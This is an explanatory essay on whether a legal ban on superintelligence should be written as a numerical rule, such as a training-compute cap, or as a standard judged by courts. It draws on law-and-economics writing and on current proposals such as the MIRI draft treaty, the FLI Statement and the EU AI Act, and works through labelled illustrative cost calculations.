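# Rules versus standards in a legal ban on superintelligence

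## What rules and standards are, and what a ban would forbid

A ban on superintelligence is a proposed law or treaty against building artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since late 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators have drafted several versions, none of them in force. The drafters fear much the same thing but disagree about how a law should define it. Some drafts set a numerical limit, such as a cap on the amount of computation used to train a model. Legal scholars call this kind of command a rule. Other drafts describe a danger, such as a system able to overpower the police and the armed forces, and leave a court or an agency to decide which systems fit the description. Scholars call this a standard. They have debated the choice between rules and standards for decades, often using speed limits and pollution as examples.

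### When a law gets its content

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. A driver can check her speedometer against the sign and know whether she is breaking the law. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. To apply it, a court would have to consider factors such as traffic and weather, as Quinlan and Wheliss note in *Rules Reign Supreme*. They borrow the law professor Carol Rose's terms, calling rules "crystal" and standards "mud."

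In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1997) distinguishes rules from standards by timing alone. A law is a rule to the extent that lawmakers give it content before people act, and a standard to the extent that adjudicators give it content afterwards. In his example, a statute might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or it might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and let a court decide, after a release, which substances are hazardous. The two statutes may end up forbidding the same chemicals, but under the list a factory owner knows which ones as soon as the statute passes.

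On this definition, rules and standards differ by degree, and the wording of a statute does not settle which one it is. Suppose a statute says only "hazardous substances", but everyone in the industry knows that judges will follow a recent government study of how dangerous each chemical is. Kaplow counts that as essentially a rule, because anyone can find out the content in advance. Precedent can also make a standard more like a rule. Once a court has held that 70 miles an hour is unreasonable on a certain road in the rain, later drivers have something close to a numerical speed limit for that road in those conditions.

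*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes whether a law is a rule from whether it is simple. A tax code consists of rules, yet few people can read it, while the standard "drive reasonably" is two words long. A standard also does not guarantee subtle judgement. A judge who applies the word "reasonable" can in theory weigh everything, but Kaplow observes that the parties to an ordinary negligence case do not commission many expert studies, and the court would not have time to read them. A jury that had to work out a tax bill from first principles would produce a much cruder result than the tax code does.

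Rules and standards can each be strict or lenient. A speed limit is a rule whether it is set at 5 or 150 miles an hour, and a standard can require the utmost care or forbid only the most reckless driving. Likewise, a cap on AI training would be a rule whether it was low enough to close most laboratories or so high that no company would ever reach it. Wanting a harsh ban is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer either form.

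### Proxies and their errors

Legislators set speed limits to prevent crashes. Speed is a proxy, meaning something easy to measure that a law uses in place of what legislators care about. A driver who goes above the limit on an empty road breaks the law but endangers nobody, so the limit is over-inclusive, meaning that it prohibits some harmless acts. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it allows some harmful ones, because a driver who stays within the limit in thick fog may still kill someone. Many laws have both faults.

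A proxy can also stop serving its purpose over time. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, calls this "governance misspecification" and gives examples. In the 1960s, the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with a threshold that began at 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. The controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries, and they may have hurt American firms. A limit on AI training could have the same problem, since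 it is also set as a number of operations.

A standard avoids this problem in principle, because it names the danger itself. But a court still has to apply it using the evidence available, and can err in either direction. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that obligations resting on a broad term such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level in every domain) may also be over- or under-inclusive, and that courts in many countries give statutory words their ordinary meaning, which may differ from the experts'. Anyone can look for a rule's errors as soon as it is published, while a standard's errors emerge case by case as courts apply it.

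### What the 2025 Statement asks for

The best-known call for a ban does not specify whether it should take the form of a rule or a standard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In its single operative sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political commentator Steve Bannon. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of 2025.

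In March 2023 the same institute published a letter that asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The 2025 sentence has no such duration or reference point, and it includes no penalty or enforcing body.

Its signatories disagree about whether it is a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The wording supports both readings. If the two conditions matter most, the natural way to write it into law is a licensing scheme with a very demanding safety test, but if the prohibition matters most, it is a criminal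 offence.

Critics immediately objected to the missing detail, and the blogger thezvi collected the exchanges in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, signed the statement but remarked that it was of course "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that any workable version would be much less pleasant to sign. He also could not see how existing research would proceed if something were banned "until proven safe". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He seems right on that narrow point, because legislators could turn the demand into a rule by naming an age and checking it against a date of birth, for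 which AI systems have no equivalent. Tegmark's example still supports the more modest claim that people can sensibly agree on an aim before they agree on a text.

The conditions for lifting the prohibition are also standards, since they don't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or in which fields. A drafter could turn "strong public buy-in" into a rule by requiring, say, a two-thirds vote in a referendum. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Bernie Sanders that quotes the Statement among its findings, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress has passed certain protections and enacted a clause expressly terminating the moratorium. The clause requirement works as a rule, because lawyers could argue for years about whether the protections are good enough but not about whether the clause exists.

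Definitions of "superintelligence" differ. The Statement's preamble defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Cognitive tasks are those people do by thinking, from research to persuasion. Hardin's press release uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks" instead. A system that beats every human at seventy out of a hundred such tasks would be a superintelligence under the press release but not under the preamble. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their American bill, sets a still lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks.

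### Counting and testing

None of these definitions includes a way for a developer to find out whether a planned system would qualify. Developers can draw on two very different kinds of evidence.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes a definite number of multiplications and additions. The total depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed in actual use, and the training time. For example, a thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at half their capacity, perform 5 × 10^17 operations a second in total and pass 10^24 in about 23 days. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, and an inspector can roughly check it from outside. *An International Agreement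 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, bases its verification plan on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips, whose supply chain is concentrated enough for governments to track.

Capability, meaning what a system can do, has no such formula. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can look at the hundreds of billions of weights and say how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation. Someone has to run the model to find out. That requires a model that is at least partly trained, and by then the developer may already have done what the law was meant to prevent. The tests themselves are also disputed. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, whose examples run to about 2023, covers disagreements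 over how researchers score and report them, over measures that make a smooth improvement look like a sudden leap, and over whether a bar exam is a meaningful test of a machine. Better tests may have met some of these complaints, but they still need a system to test.

Compute is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for capability, which is closer to what the law is meant to prevent but hard to establish. Scher and colleagues, who favor the compute approach, concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that a given amount of compute produces a more capable model as algorithms improve.

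### What a ban could attach to

Lawmakers could base a ban on at least six things, including compute and capability. They could draft any of these bans to be more like a rule or more like a standard, but each fits one form more naturally than the other.

A limit on training compute is the most rule-like option. Scher and colleagues offer their draft treaty as one form the Statement's prohibition could take. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. A developer can tell which category a project falls in before training starts. The parties could change the thresholds later and the treaty would still be a rule, as long as developers learned of each change before they acted.

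The same draft's limit on hardware is nearly as firm. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But a vague phrase can undermine a numerical threshold, as it does in the data-centre bill. The bill covers any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI work, which is a rule. It also covers any site that develops or operates AI models "at scale", which is a standard. Because meeting either test is enough, the builder of a 15-megawatt site cannot assume the bill doesn't apply.

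A ban based on tested capability can fall anywhere between a rule and a standard. "No system that scores above 90 on this named test" would be a rule, though an awkward one because the developer learns the score late, while "No system with dangerous hacking ability" would be a standard. A list of forbidden abilities falls between the two, and where it falls depends on how open-ended its heading is. The American bill, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), lists six traits under the heading of anything that "could lead to" superintelligence.

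Limits on research tend to be closer to standards than to rules. Scher and colleagues want to limit research into training algorithms, because better algorithms would let developers make progress under any cap on compute, and they want those limits to be as narrow as possible. A regulator could publish a list of forbidden techniques, which would be fairly close to a rule. But research has no unit of measurement, and researchers often do not know where their work will lead. The more a ban relies on a phrase like "research that advances towards superintelligence", the more regulators and courts will have to decide what it forbids after the research has been done.

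Intent is harder for a court to apply as a rule than for developers, who presumably know their own aims. The court has to reconstruct those aims later from documents and testimony, and the definition of what the developers aimed to build may itself be open. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, also covers recklessness, meaning going ahead despite a serious risk that a reasonable person would not have taken. The recklessness test is fully a standard because it depends on what is "reasonable", just as a requirement to drive at a "reasonable speed" does.

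A ban could target outcomes, at the far end of the range, by punishing whoever builds a system that goes on to do catastrophic harm. Developers would learn almost nothing from such a law about which training runs to avoid. A worse problem is that enforcement requires a court that survives the harm, as one would after a chemical spill, and there may be no court after a machine has overpowered the government. Drafters who care about outcomes therefore tend to forbid the capacity to cause them, so they again need tests for capability.

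Officials can still apply a standard before a disaster happens. Kaplow notes that when officials rule on future conduct, as in licensing, the difference in timing between rules and standards may not matter, because the decision comes before the conduct has any effect. An agency that had to approve every large training run could apply a vague standard, such as whether the resulting system might overpower human authorities. The developer would then have an answer before training began, though not before it had hired staff and bought chips.

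### Four points of comparison

A lawmaker choosing among these forms can compare them on four points. The first is the cost of compliance, which includes what developers must spend to learn whether a project is lawful and what governments must spend to check. Kaplow's economic analysis of rules and standards bears directly on this cost. The second is evasion near the line. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, developers know exactly how much they can do without breaking it, while under a standard they can argue over the wording. The third is fit with new methods, because a law that describes how developers build AI today may not cover what they build in five years. The fourth is how much permitted work the ban deters, such as a lawful university project that nobody starts because no one is sure it is legal.

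## How the costs of rules and standards compare

A law costs money when officials write it, when people work out what it requires of them, and when a court decides whether somebody broke it. Kaplow (1992) compares rules and standards by adding up these costs and then considering how each form changes what people do. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, had already argued that total cost should decide which form a legislature uses, and Kaplow credits them with several of the points below about legal costs and behaviour.

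### Writing the law, learning it and applying it

A rule costs more to write than a standard, but less each time someone has to use it. In the earlier water-pollution example, the list of forbidden substances is expensive to write because someone has to study each chemical and decide how much of it is safe. A legislature that simply bans "hazardous" substances avoids that expense at first. But a factory owner who wants to comply then has to commission her own study and guess how a judge would rule, and if she ends up in court, the judge has to work through the same question. Under the list, both of them can look up the answer.

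Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. In Kaplow's example, many small dry cleaners dispose of the same few fluids. Few could discover the environmental effects alone, and it would be wasteful for each to try, so the government should do the research once and publish the permitted methods. But for a chemical that hardly anyone uses, officials could spend a great deal specifying safe disposal in situations that never come up. Fon and Parisi report in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules* that Ehrlich and Posner predicted legislators would use rules more often where conduct is similar.

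The relevant frequency is how often people have to consult the law, which may have little to do with how often they sue. People might comply with a clear rule on cleaning fluids thousands of times and almost never go to court over it. Negligence suits are common, but some of them concern accidents so unusual that nobody could sensibly have written a rule for them in advance.

Fon and Parisi put the trade-off into a formula. Suppose a law applies N times, each application is worth V and costs C to adjudicate, and writing the law costs F. V, C and F all depend on how detailed the law is, and the lawmaker should choose the level of detail that maximises N × V − F − N × C. Extra detail raises F once but raises V and lowers C every time the law applies, so the more often a law applies, the more detailed it should be. F also depends on how hard it is to pass laws. Bargaining between political parties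 raises it, more for a detailed law than for a vague one. Bargaining could be a large part of the cost of writing a treaty against superintelligence, because governments would have to agree on every number in it.

People usually behave differently under a rule than under a standard, which the comparison so far has ignored. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, by the law professor Eric Posner (not the Posner of the 1974 article), divides the problem into cases. If nobody will learn the law in either form, the legislature need only compare the cost of writing a rule with the expected cost of enforcing a standard. If everybody will take legal advice either way, the comparison must also include the fees for that advice. If people would look up a rule but would not pay a lawyer to predict how a standard would be applied, the rule also changes the number of accidents, because informed people take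 better precautions. A real population is a mixture of all these cases.

Kaplow argues that rules encourage lawful conduct as well as deterring unlawful conduct. A developer who can tell that a project is lawful goes ahead with it, and one who can tell that it is unlawful is more likely to stop. A court applying a standard might draw finer distinctions than any rule, but those distinctions only affect conduct if people can predict them, and often they can't.

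Not everyone will check what a law requires, even when checking is inexpensive. In his analysis of how detailed laws should be, Kaplow notes that people with little to gain from an activity may just give it up, people with a great deal to gain may go ahead without checking, and those in between will check. The companies closest to building superintelligence presumably expect to gain the most from it, so the size of the penalty in a ban may do more to restrain them than clear wording does.

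Precedent gradually turns a standard into something like a rule, so Kaplow asks why the legislature should not write the rule at the start. Someone has to do the research eventually, and people have no guidance until a court decides a case. The main argument for waiting is that officials may learn something in the meantime. But a lawsuit provides only one data point, at an unpredictable time, and commissioning a study may be a better way to learn.

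### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the costs combine. Suppose a rule on AI training costs $50m to write, and a developer spends $0.1m each time it checks a planned training run against it. A standard costs nothing to write, but each decision requires $2m of legal and technical advice, and one decision in twenty leads to a dispute costing $5m. Disputes add an average of $0.25m, so the standard costs $2.25m per decision. The rule saves $2.15m per decision, which recovers the cost of writing it after about 23 decisions (50 / 2.15). For 10 decisions, the standard costs $22.5m and the rule costs $51m. For 100 decisions, the standard costs $225m and the rule costs $60m.

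How long the rule lasts matters as much as how many people use it. The table shows total costs if developers make ten such decisions a year.

| Years in force | Standard | Rule written once | Rule rewritten every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22.5m | $51m | $51m |
| 3 | $67.5m | $53m | $153m |
| 5 | $112.5m | $55m | $255m |

A rule that lasts pays for itself during the third year. If officials have to repeat the research every year at full price, the rule never pays for itself, because each version needs more than 23 decisions to break even and gets only ten. The American export controls on high-performance computers fall between these two cases, as officials revised them six times within a decade. If each version cost $50m, the original and six revisions would cost $350m, and the rule would need about 16 decisions a year to be cheaper than a standard.

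Ehrlich and Posner had observed that detailed rules go out of date faster than general ones. Fon and Parisi added this problem, which they call obsolescence, to the earlier economic models. In Fon and Parisi's model, faster change favors a less specific law, and more frequent use favors a more specific one. Both are plausibly increasing in AI, so the ideal amount of detail could rise or fall.

The last column of the table probably overstates the cost of rules, though. Officials would not have to start from nothing to change a compute cap from 10^24 to 10^23 operations. If each annual revision cost $5m, the rule would cost $75m over five years, well below the standard's $112.5m. The column also seems to understate the cost of the standard by holding the price of advice at $2m while the technology changes. Kaplow points out that the meaning of a standard can shift without announcement, and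 the prospect of such shifts makes the standard harder and more expensive to predict. Tax and environmental law consist largely of detailed rules, and he sees no sign that they change more slowly than the law of negligence.

Frequent revision also imposes a cost that the table leaves out. A company that buys chips for runs just under the cap may find them much less useful after the next revision. Kaplow argues that, in general, the government should not compensate companies for losses like this or exempt what they have already bought. If a product turns out to be too dangerous to sell, the money spent on making it is a real loss to society, and investors who expect compensation will put too much into products of that kind. On this reasoning, a developer should bear the risk that the cap will fall, just as it bears the risk that a competitor will build something better.

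The same example can illustrate the effect of precedent. If one decision in twenty leads to a dispute, the first judgment arrives after 20 decisions on average. By then developers have spent $45m ($40m on advice and $5m on the dispute), compared with $52m under the rule. If that judgment settled the law completely, everyone could rely on it and the standard would stay slightly cheaper for good. But a judgment about one AI system is unlikely to settle that much about the next. At ten decisions a year, developers would also wait an average of two years for the first judgment, which is a long time to leave the meaning of a ban open.

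Posner doubts that legislators could ever do this arithmetic. They would need to know such things as the cost of writing the rule, the price of legal advice, and the probability of an accident when people are informed and when they are not. They could hold hearings to find out, but deciding whether the hearings were worth holding would raise the same kind of problem. If the hearings did produce all the relevant numbers, the legislature would know enough to write the rule and would have no reason to leave the work to a court. He observes that legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws instead. He doesn't think any of this is fatal to economic analysis, and agrees that a model can usefully draw attention to things that nobody can measure precisely. The figure of 23 is useful mainly in this way, because it identifies what a drafter would need to estimate.

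### How many decisions a ban would cover

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each starts only a few very large training runs. If the ban covered only those, it might require ten or twenty decisions a year, and on the invented figures a standard would be cheaper at first. But the number of decisions depends heavily on where the drafters set the threshold.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets an approval tier starting at 10^22 operations and a ban above 10^24. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000, would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in roughly four years, if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at half capacity. A small company or a well-funded university department could therefore need approval, and there could easily be hundreds of decisions a year. At 500 decisions, the illustrative rule costs $100m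 in its first year and the standard costs $1,125m.

That comparison makes the rule look better than it should, because it assumes that the same 500 developers would need advice under a standard, and most would not. A hospital training a modest model to read scans does not need a $2m legal opinion to know that its system cannot overpower the army. If only 20 of the 500 were close enough to the danger to be in real doubt, the standard would cost $45m, less than half as much as the rule. A low threshold makes it cheap for each developer to check whether the rule applies, but many more developers have to check. The simple comparison is more reliable for a cap set near the frontier, because most of the developers who must count their compute would also have to worry under a standard.

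The similarity of the regulated cases matters as well as their frequency. Every training run has a total number of operations, so a single rule based on that total can cover very different projects. The capabilities of the resulting systems vary far more. Ehrlich and Posner's prediction therefore suggests a rule for the amount of training and a standard for the danger, which doesn't help much in choosing between a rule and a standard.

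### What compliance costs under existing laws

The closest working example of a compute threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, whose provisions have applied in stages since February 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the Act presumes, unless someone proves otherwise, that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider then has special obligations. GPT-4 and similar models already qualify. A drafter following Posner's account of how legislatures work might copy this number into a ban and save most of the $50m. But the Act regulates such models, whereas a ban at the same level would forbid repeating training runs that companies completed years ago.

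Counting the operations should be cheap for most developers, though the count is not always exact. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that a developer that queries another company's closed model while building its own often cannot know how much compute those queries used. The paper recommends that developers make and document reasonable estimates, and that regulators publish acceptable methods and margins of error. Under a ban, this imprecision would matter to few developers. With a cap of 10^24, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10^23 operations would stay under the cap even if its count were too low by a factor of two. For a developer planning 9 × 10^23, the same error would put it over the cap, so it would have to pay for better accounting or train a smaller model.

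The expensive part of the European system comes after a model's training compute has been counted. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), providers of models with systemic risk must give the EU's AI Office, on request, full access to internal documents about how they develop their models, including their risk-management protocols. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A plain ban on training above a threshold would need less of this paperwork, because nobody could lawfully have a model above the threshold to document. An approval tier like the one in the draft treaty would require much of the same paperwork.

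Most published cost estimates concern another part of the Act, its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to decide who gets access to education. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites estimates that assessing whether a system complies may take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500, and may account for up to 17% of a project's total expense. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) also gives the 17% figure, along with an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both papers take the 17% from the same 2021 study, which predates the final text of the Act, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figure. Even for a law that already exists, estimates of the cost of compliance differ by a factor of more than fifty, though they don't all cover the same systems or duties.

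These figures are far below the $2m per decision in the illustration. If advice cost $0.4m, close to the higher estimate, the rule would need about 91 decisions to pay for itself. If advice cost close to the lower estimate, the rule would need more than 300. The case for a rule could therefore depend on an overestimate of legal fees. However, a developer subject to the ban would surely pay more for advice than these figures suggest, though nobody knows how much more. A company assessing an ordinary high-risk product can consult long and fairly specific legislation, but a developer trying to predict whether a court would find its next model capable of overpowering human authorities would have no earlier judgments to read, and might face prison if it guessed wrong.

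The expense burdens small developers most. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) notes that small companies and individual developers often lack the expertise to interpret the Act's legal terms. It studies tools that have appeared in response, which help developers assess their systems against the law. As in Kaplow's dry-cleaning example, many small businesses have similar questions, and it is cheaper for someone to answer them once. The same reason would apply to using rules for the smallest projects covered by a ban with a low threshold.

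Software might also narrow the cost gap between rules and standards. *AIReg-Bench* tested how well ten leading language models could assess whether fictional high-risk systems complied with the Act, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that such automated methods are unavoidable because human experts cannot keep up with large and constantly changing systems. If a machine could predict a court's decision for a few dollars, the main cost of a standard would almost disappear. But the machine would need past decisions to base its prediction on, so automation should help most with standards that courts have already applied many times, and least with a new one about a system that nobody has built.

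Kaplow distinguishes the cost of learning what the law requires from the cost of learning the facts about one's own conduct, as when a factory tests the chemicals in its waste. Under a ban on systems that score above 90 on a named test, learning the facts is the expensive part, because the developer learns the score only after paying for the training. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 555,000 hours of chip time, all of it wasted if the model turns out to be illegal. Estimates from smaller models or tests during training might reduce the waste, but checking compliance would still cost more than multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run.

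Somebody must also design the test. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which covers nine AI safety practices including model evaluations, separates the question of who should specify a requirement from how specific it should be. An agency that designs one official test pays for it once. If the law leaves the design to developers, each of them pays for its own test, and a court may still reject it. Kaplow mentions that governments might still leave the design to developers, because regulators may care more about their own costs than about everybody else's.

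### The cost of mistakes

The calculations so far leave out the harm done by wrong decisions, and a fairly small difference in accuracy can outweigh everything the rule saves on lawyers. Suppose that the rule blocks one harmless project in every ten decisions, at a loss of $30m each time, while the standard blocks one in fifty. These errors add $3m per decision to the cost of the rule and $0.6m to the cost of the standard, which brings the totals to $3.1m and $2.85m. The rule is then more expensive however many decisions there are, even before counting the cost of writing it.

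A standard lets officials see more before they decide, though it is not always more accurate, since a hurried court may do worse than a careful list. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that does not know how much compliance costs each firm. Under a rule, the regulator has to set the requirement without that information. Under a standard, it first watches what the firms do, infers their costs, and sets a more suitable requirement, although firms that expect this may behave strategically. This advantage depends on firms being free to take a first step before the regulator responds. With pollution or most consumer products, that step does limited damage, but a ban on superintelligence exists because the first step might leave regulators no chance to respond.

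The law can also err in the other direction, by letting a dangerous system through, and this greatly changes the comparison. Suppose the harm from such a system is $10 trillion, which is a low figure for the loss of human control over the world. If one form of law lets such a system through one more time per million decisions than the other, it adds an average expected cost of $10m per decision, several times the whole cost of advice and disputes. The number of decisions then hardly matters, and the better form is whichever misses fewer dangerous systems. We can't tell which that is from the invented figures, since a compute cap misses dangerous systems trained below the cap, while a standard misses those whose developers sincerely but wrongly believe them to be safe.

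### When one mistake could be irreversible

Kaplow's theory covers all kinds of law, but his examples are chemical spills, careless drivers and tax returns. In these cases the harm is limited and the same situation recurs, so courts can wait for precedent to develop and correct their mistakes in later cases. If the first serious failure could be the last, a standard that courts define only through litigation over harm may be defined too late. This objection is more to the timing of the decision than to vague wording, and Steven Shavell, another economist of law, has analysed that timing directly.

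Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983 working paper, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares making people pay for accidents afterwards with controlling their behaviour beforehand. He bases the comparison on four considerations. Liability works better when private parties know more about the risks than officials do. Regulation works better when those responsible could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. The fourth consideration is the administrative cost of each system.

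His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), formalises the problem with liability. Ideally, a company would choose the level of care that minimises the cost of that care plus the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. A company that faces only liability counts less than the full damage. It caps the damage at the value of its own assets and multiplies the result by the chance that somebody sues.

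In another example with invented numbers, a company can spend $10bn on a safety measure that reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The measure is worth $50bn to society, so the company should adopt it. But if the company has $200bn in assets, it can lose at most $200bn, so the measure reduces its expected liability by only $1bn. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that a court will be able to hear the case, the reduction falls to $100m. A company that considered only its own liability would not spend $10bn to save that much. The threat of prison could deter executives whose company cannot pay the damages, but it also requires a court that still functions after the catastrophe.

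Regulation also has a weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot observe how dangerous each party is, so it sets one requirement for everyone, based on the average risk. This demands too much care from safer parties and too little from more dangerous ones. A compute cap has the same defect. Shavell finds that using both methods together is generally best, because the threat of liability makes the riskier parties do more than the regulator requires, and the regulator can then demand somewhat less of everyone. But when liability is weak enough, because the harm far exceeds anyone's assets or a lawsuit is very unlikely, it adds nothing and regulation alone is optimal. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence clearly fits that description. Liability would still be useful for lesser harms, such as a system damaging a bank, because the court and the defendant would both still exist afterward.

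The point about knowledge is harder to apply. Developers know their own systems better than any official does, which favours liability. But Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the general level of risk that the parties don't. If the parties underestimate the danger, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for the consequences, and a regulator can correct this. Governments may not understand the dangers of superintelligence better than the companies do, but they don't need to in order to see that the companies would bear only a small part of the loss.

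All this favours acting before the harm, but not necessarily through a rule, since a licensing agency can apply a standard in advance. Licensing would avoid the worst problem with waiting for a lawsuit, but it would be expensive. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell 2011) points out that courts applying a negligence standard examine conduct only when harm has occurred, so they have far fewer cases and can examine each more closely. An agency that must approve every run loses that saving. In the illustration, if each approval required both the $2m of advice and a $5m proceeding, the standard would cost $7m per decision and the rule would pay for itself after eight decisions instead of 24. An extra $7m or so per run is trivial beside the harm in question if the ban covers a dozen frontier runs a year, but if it reaches hundreds of small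 developers, that expense would probably close most of their projects.

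## The case for a numerical limit on training

Supporters of a numerical limit think officials can't judge each training run on its merits, because nobody has a way to tell which runs are dangerous. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prefer to limit what AI systems can do. They settled on limiting training compute because a developer can count it in advance, whereas a test for dangerous abilities may come too late to contain the system.

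The team lists other advantages in a companion post, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Training compute tracks capability reasonably well, especially if the law also stops training methods from improving. A developer is less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a capability limit. The team concedes that good data and algorithms can make a small training run produce a more capable model than a large one, and that experts still disagree about some details of how to count compute.

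Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar view in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He distinguishes AI development that governments should prohibit from development they should manage. He argues that institutions can deal with grey areas when they manage existing general-purpose systems, but that a prohibition needs limits that are as unambiguous as possible.

### Working up to the legal line

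In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernandez (2025) draws on her knowledge of how companies treat the law to argue for a precise definition. She criticises proposals that define the banned technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. Ordinary criminal law can tolerate vague terms, she says, because society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, and because the threat of prison deters people from conduct that might be illegal. She expects a ban on AGI to look more like the EU's AI Act, under which companies pay fines for selling or using certain systems but may still build them internally. Company lawyers would then identify the grey areas and advise their clients how to work within them.

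Her main comparison is with tax. Multinational companies come as close to tax evasion as they can without committing it, and can prove with audited books that they have obeyed the law. She guesses that they get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. She thinks a ban on AGI that is "80% avoided" would be too dangerous, so she wants a precise threshold, backed by strict liability (liability without proof of intent or carelessness) and by penalties too large to write off as a business expense.

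The tax example doesn't quite support her conclusion. Tax law consists largely of detailed rules, and companies can go right up to the line because they know where it is. Her example shows that firms will exploit a boundary, but not that a precise boundary is harder to exploit than a vague one. The better argument for precision is that a numerical limit can prevent harm even if developers go right up to it, provided that lawmakers set it well below the danger. A company that stops just short of tax evasion has already cost the treasury money, whereas a developer that stops just short of 10^24 operations has done no harm if the danger begins at 10^26.

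Hernandez does not want a compute cap. She calls it a "blunt proxy" that policymakers will choose because it is easy to measure, and she expects companies to comply with it while defeating its purpose. She would rather set thresholds for a model's ability to do things such as copy itself without human help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive systematically, though she offers these only as examples. Her argument supports a precise limit but does not show that the limit should be on compute. MIRI prefers compute because nobody can test a model for deception before training it.

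### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, sets one limit for training new models and a lower one for modifying existing models.

| Operations used | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
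| 10^23 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The lower limit exists because of models that developers have already released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not realistically stop people from running those models, but they could stop large modifications. The draft therefore treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as further training.

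A numerical limit also needs rules for counting. Chips can work with numbers of different precision. The draft counts the operations in the format used or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by changing the format. "Training run" covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and training by trial and error.

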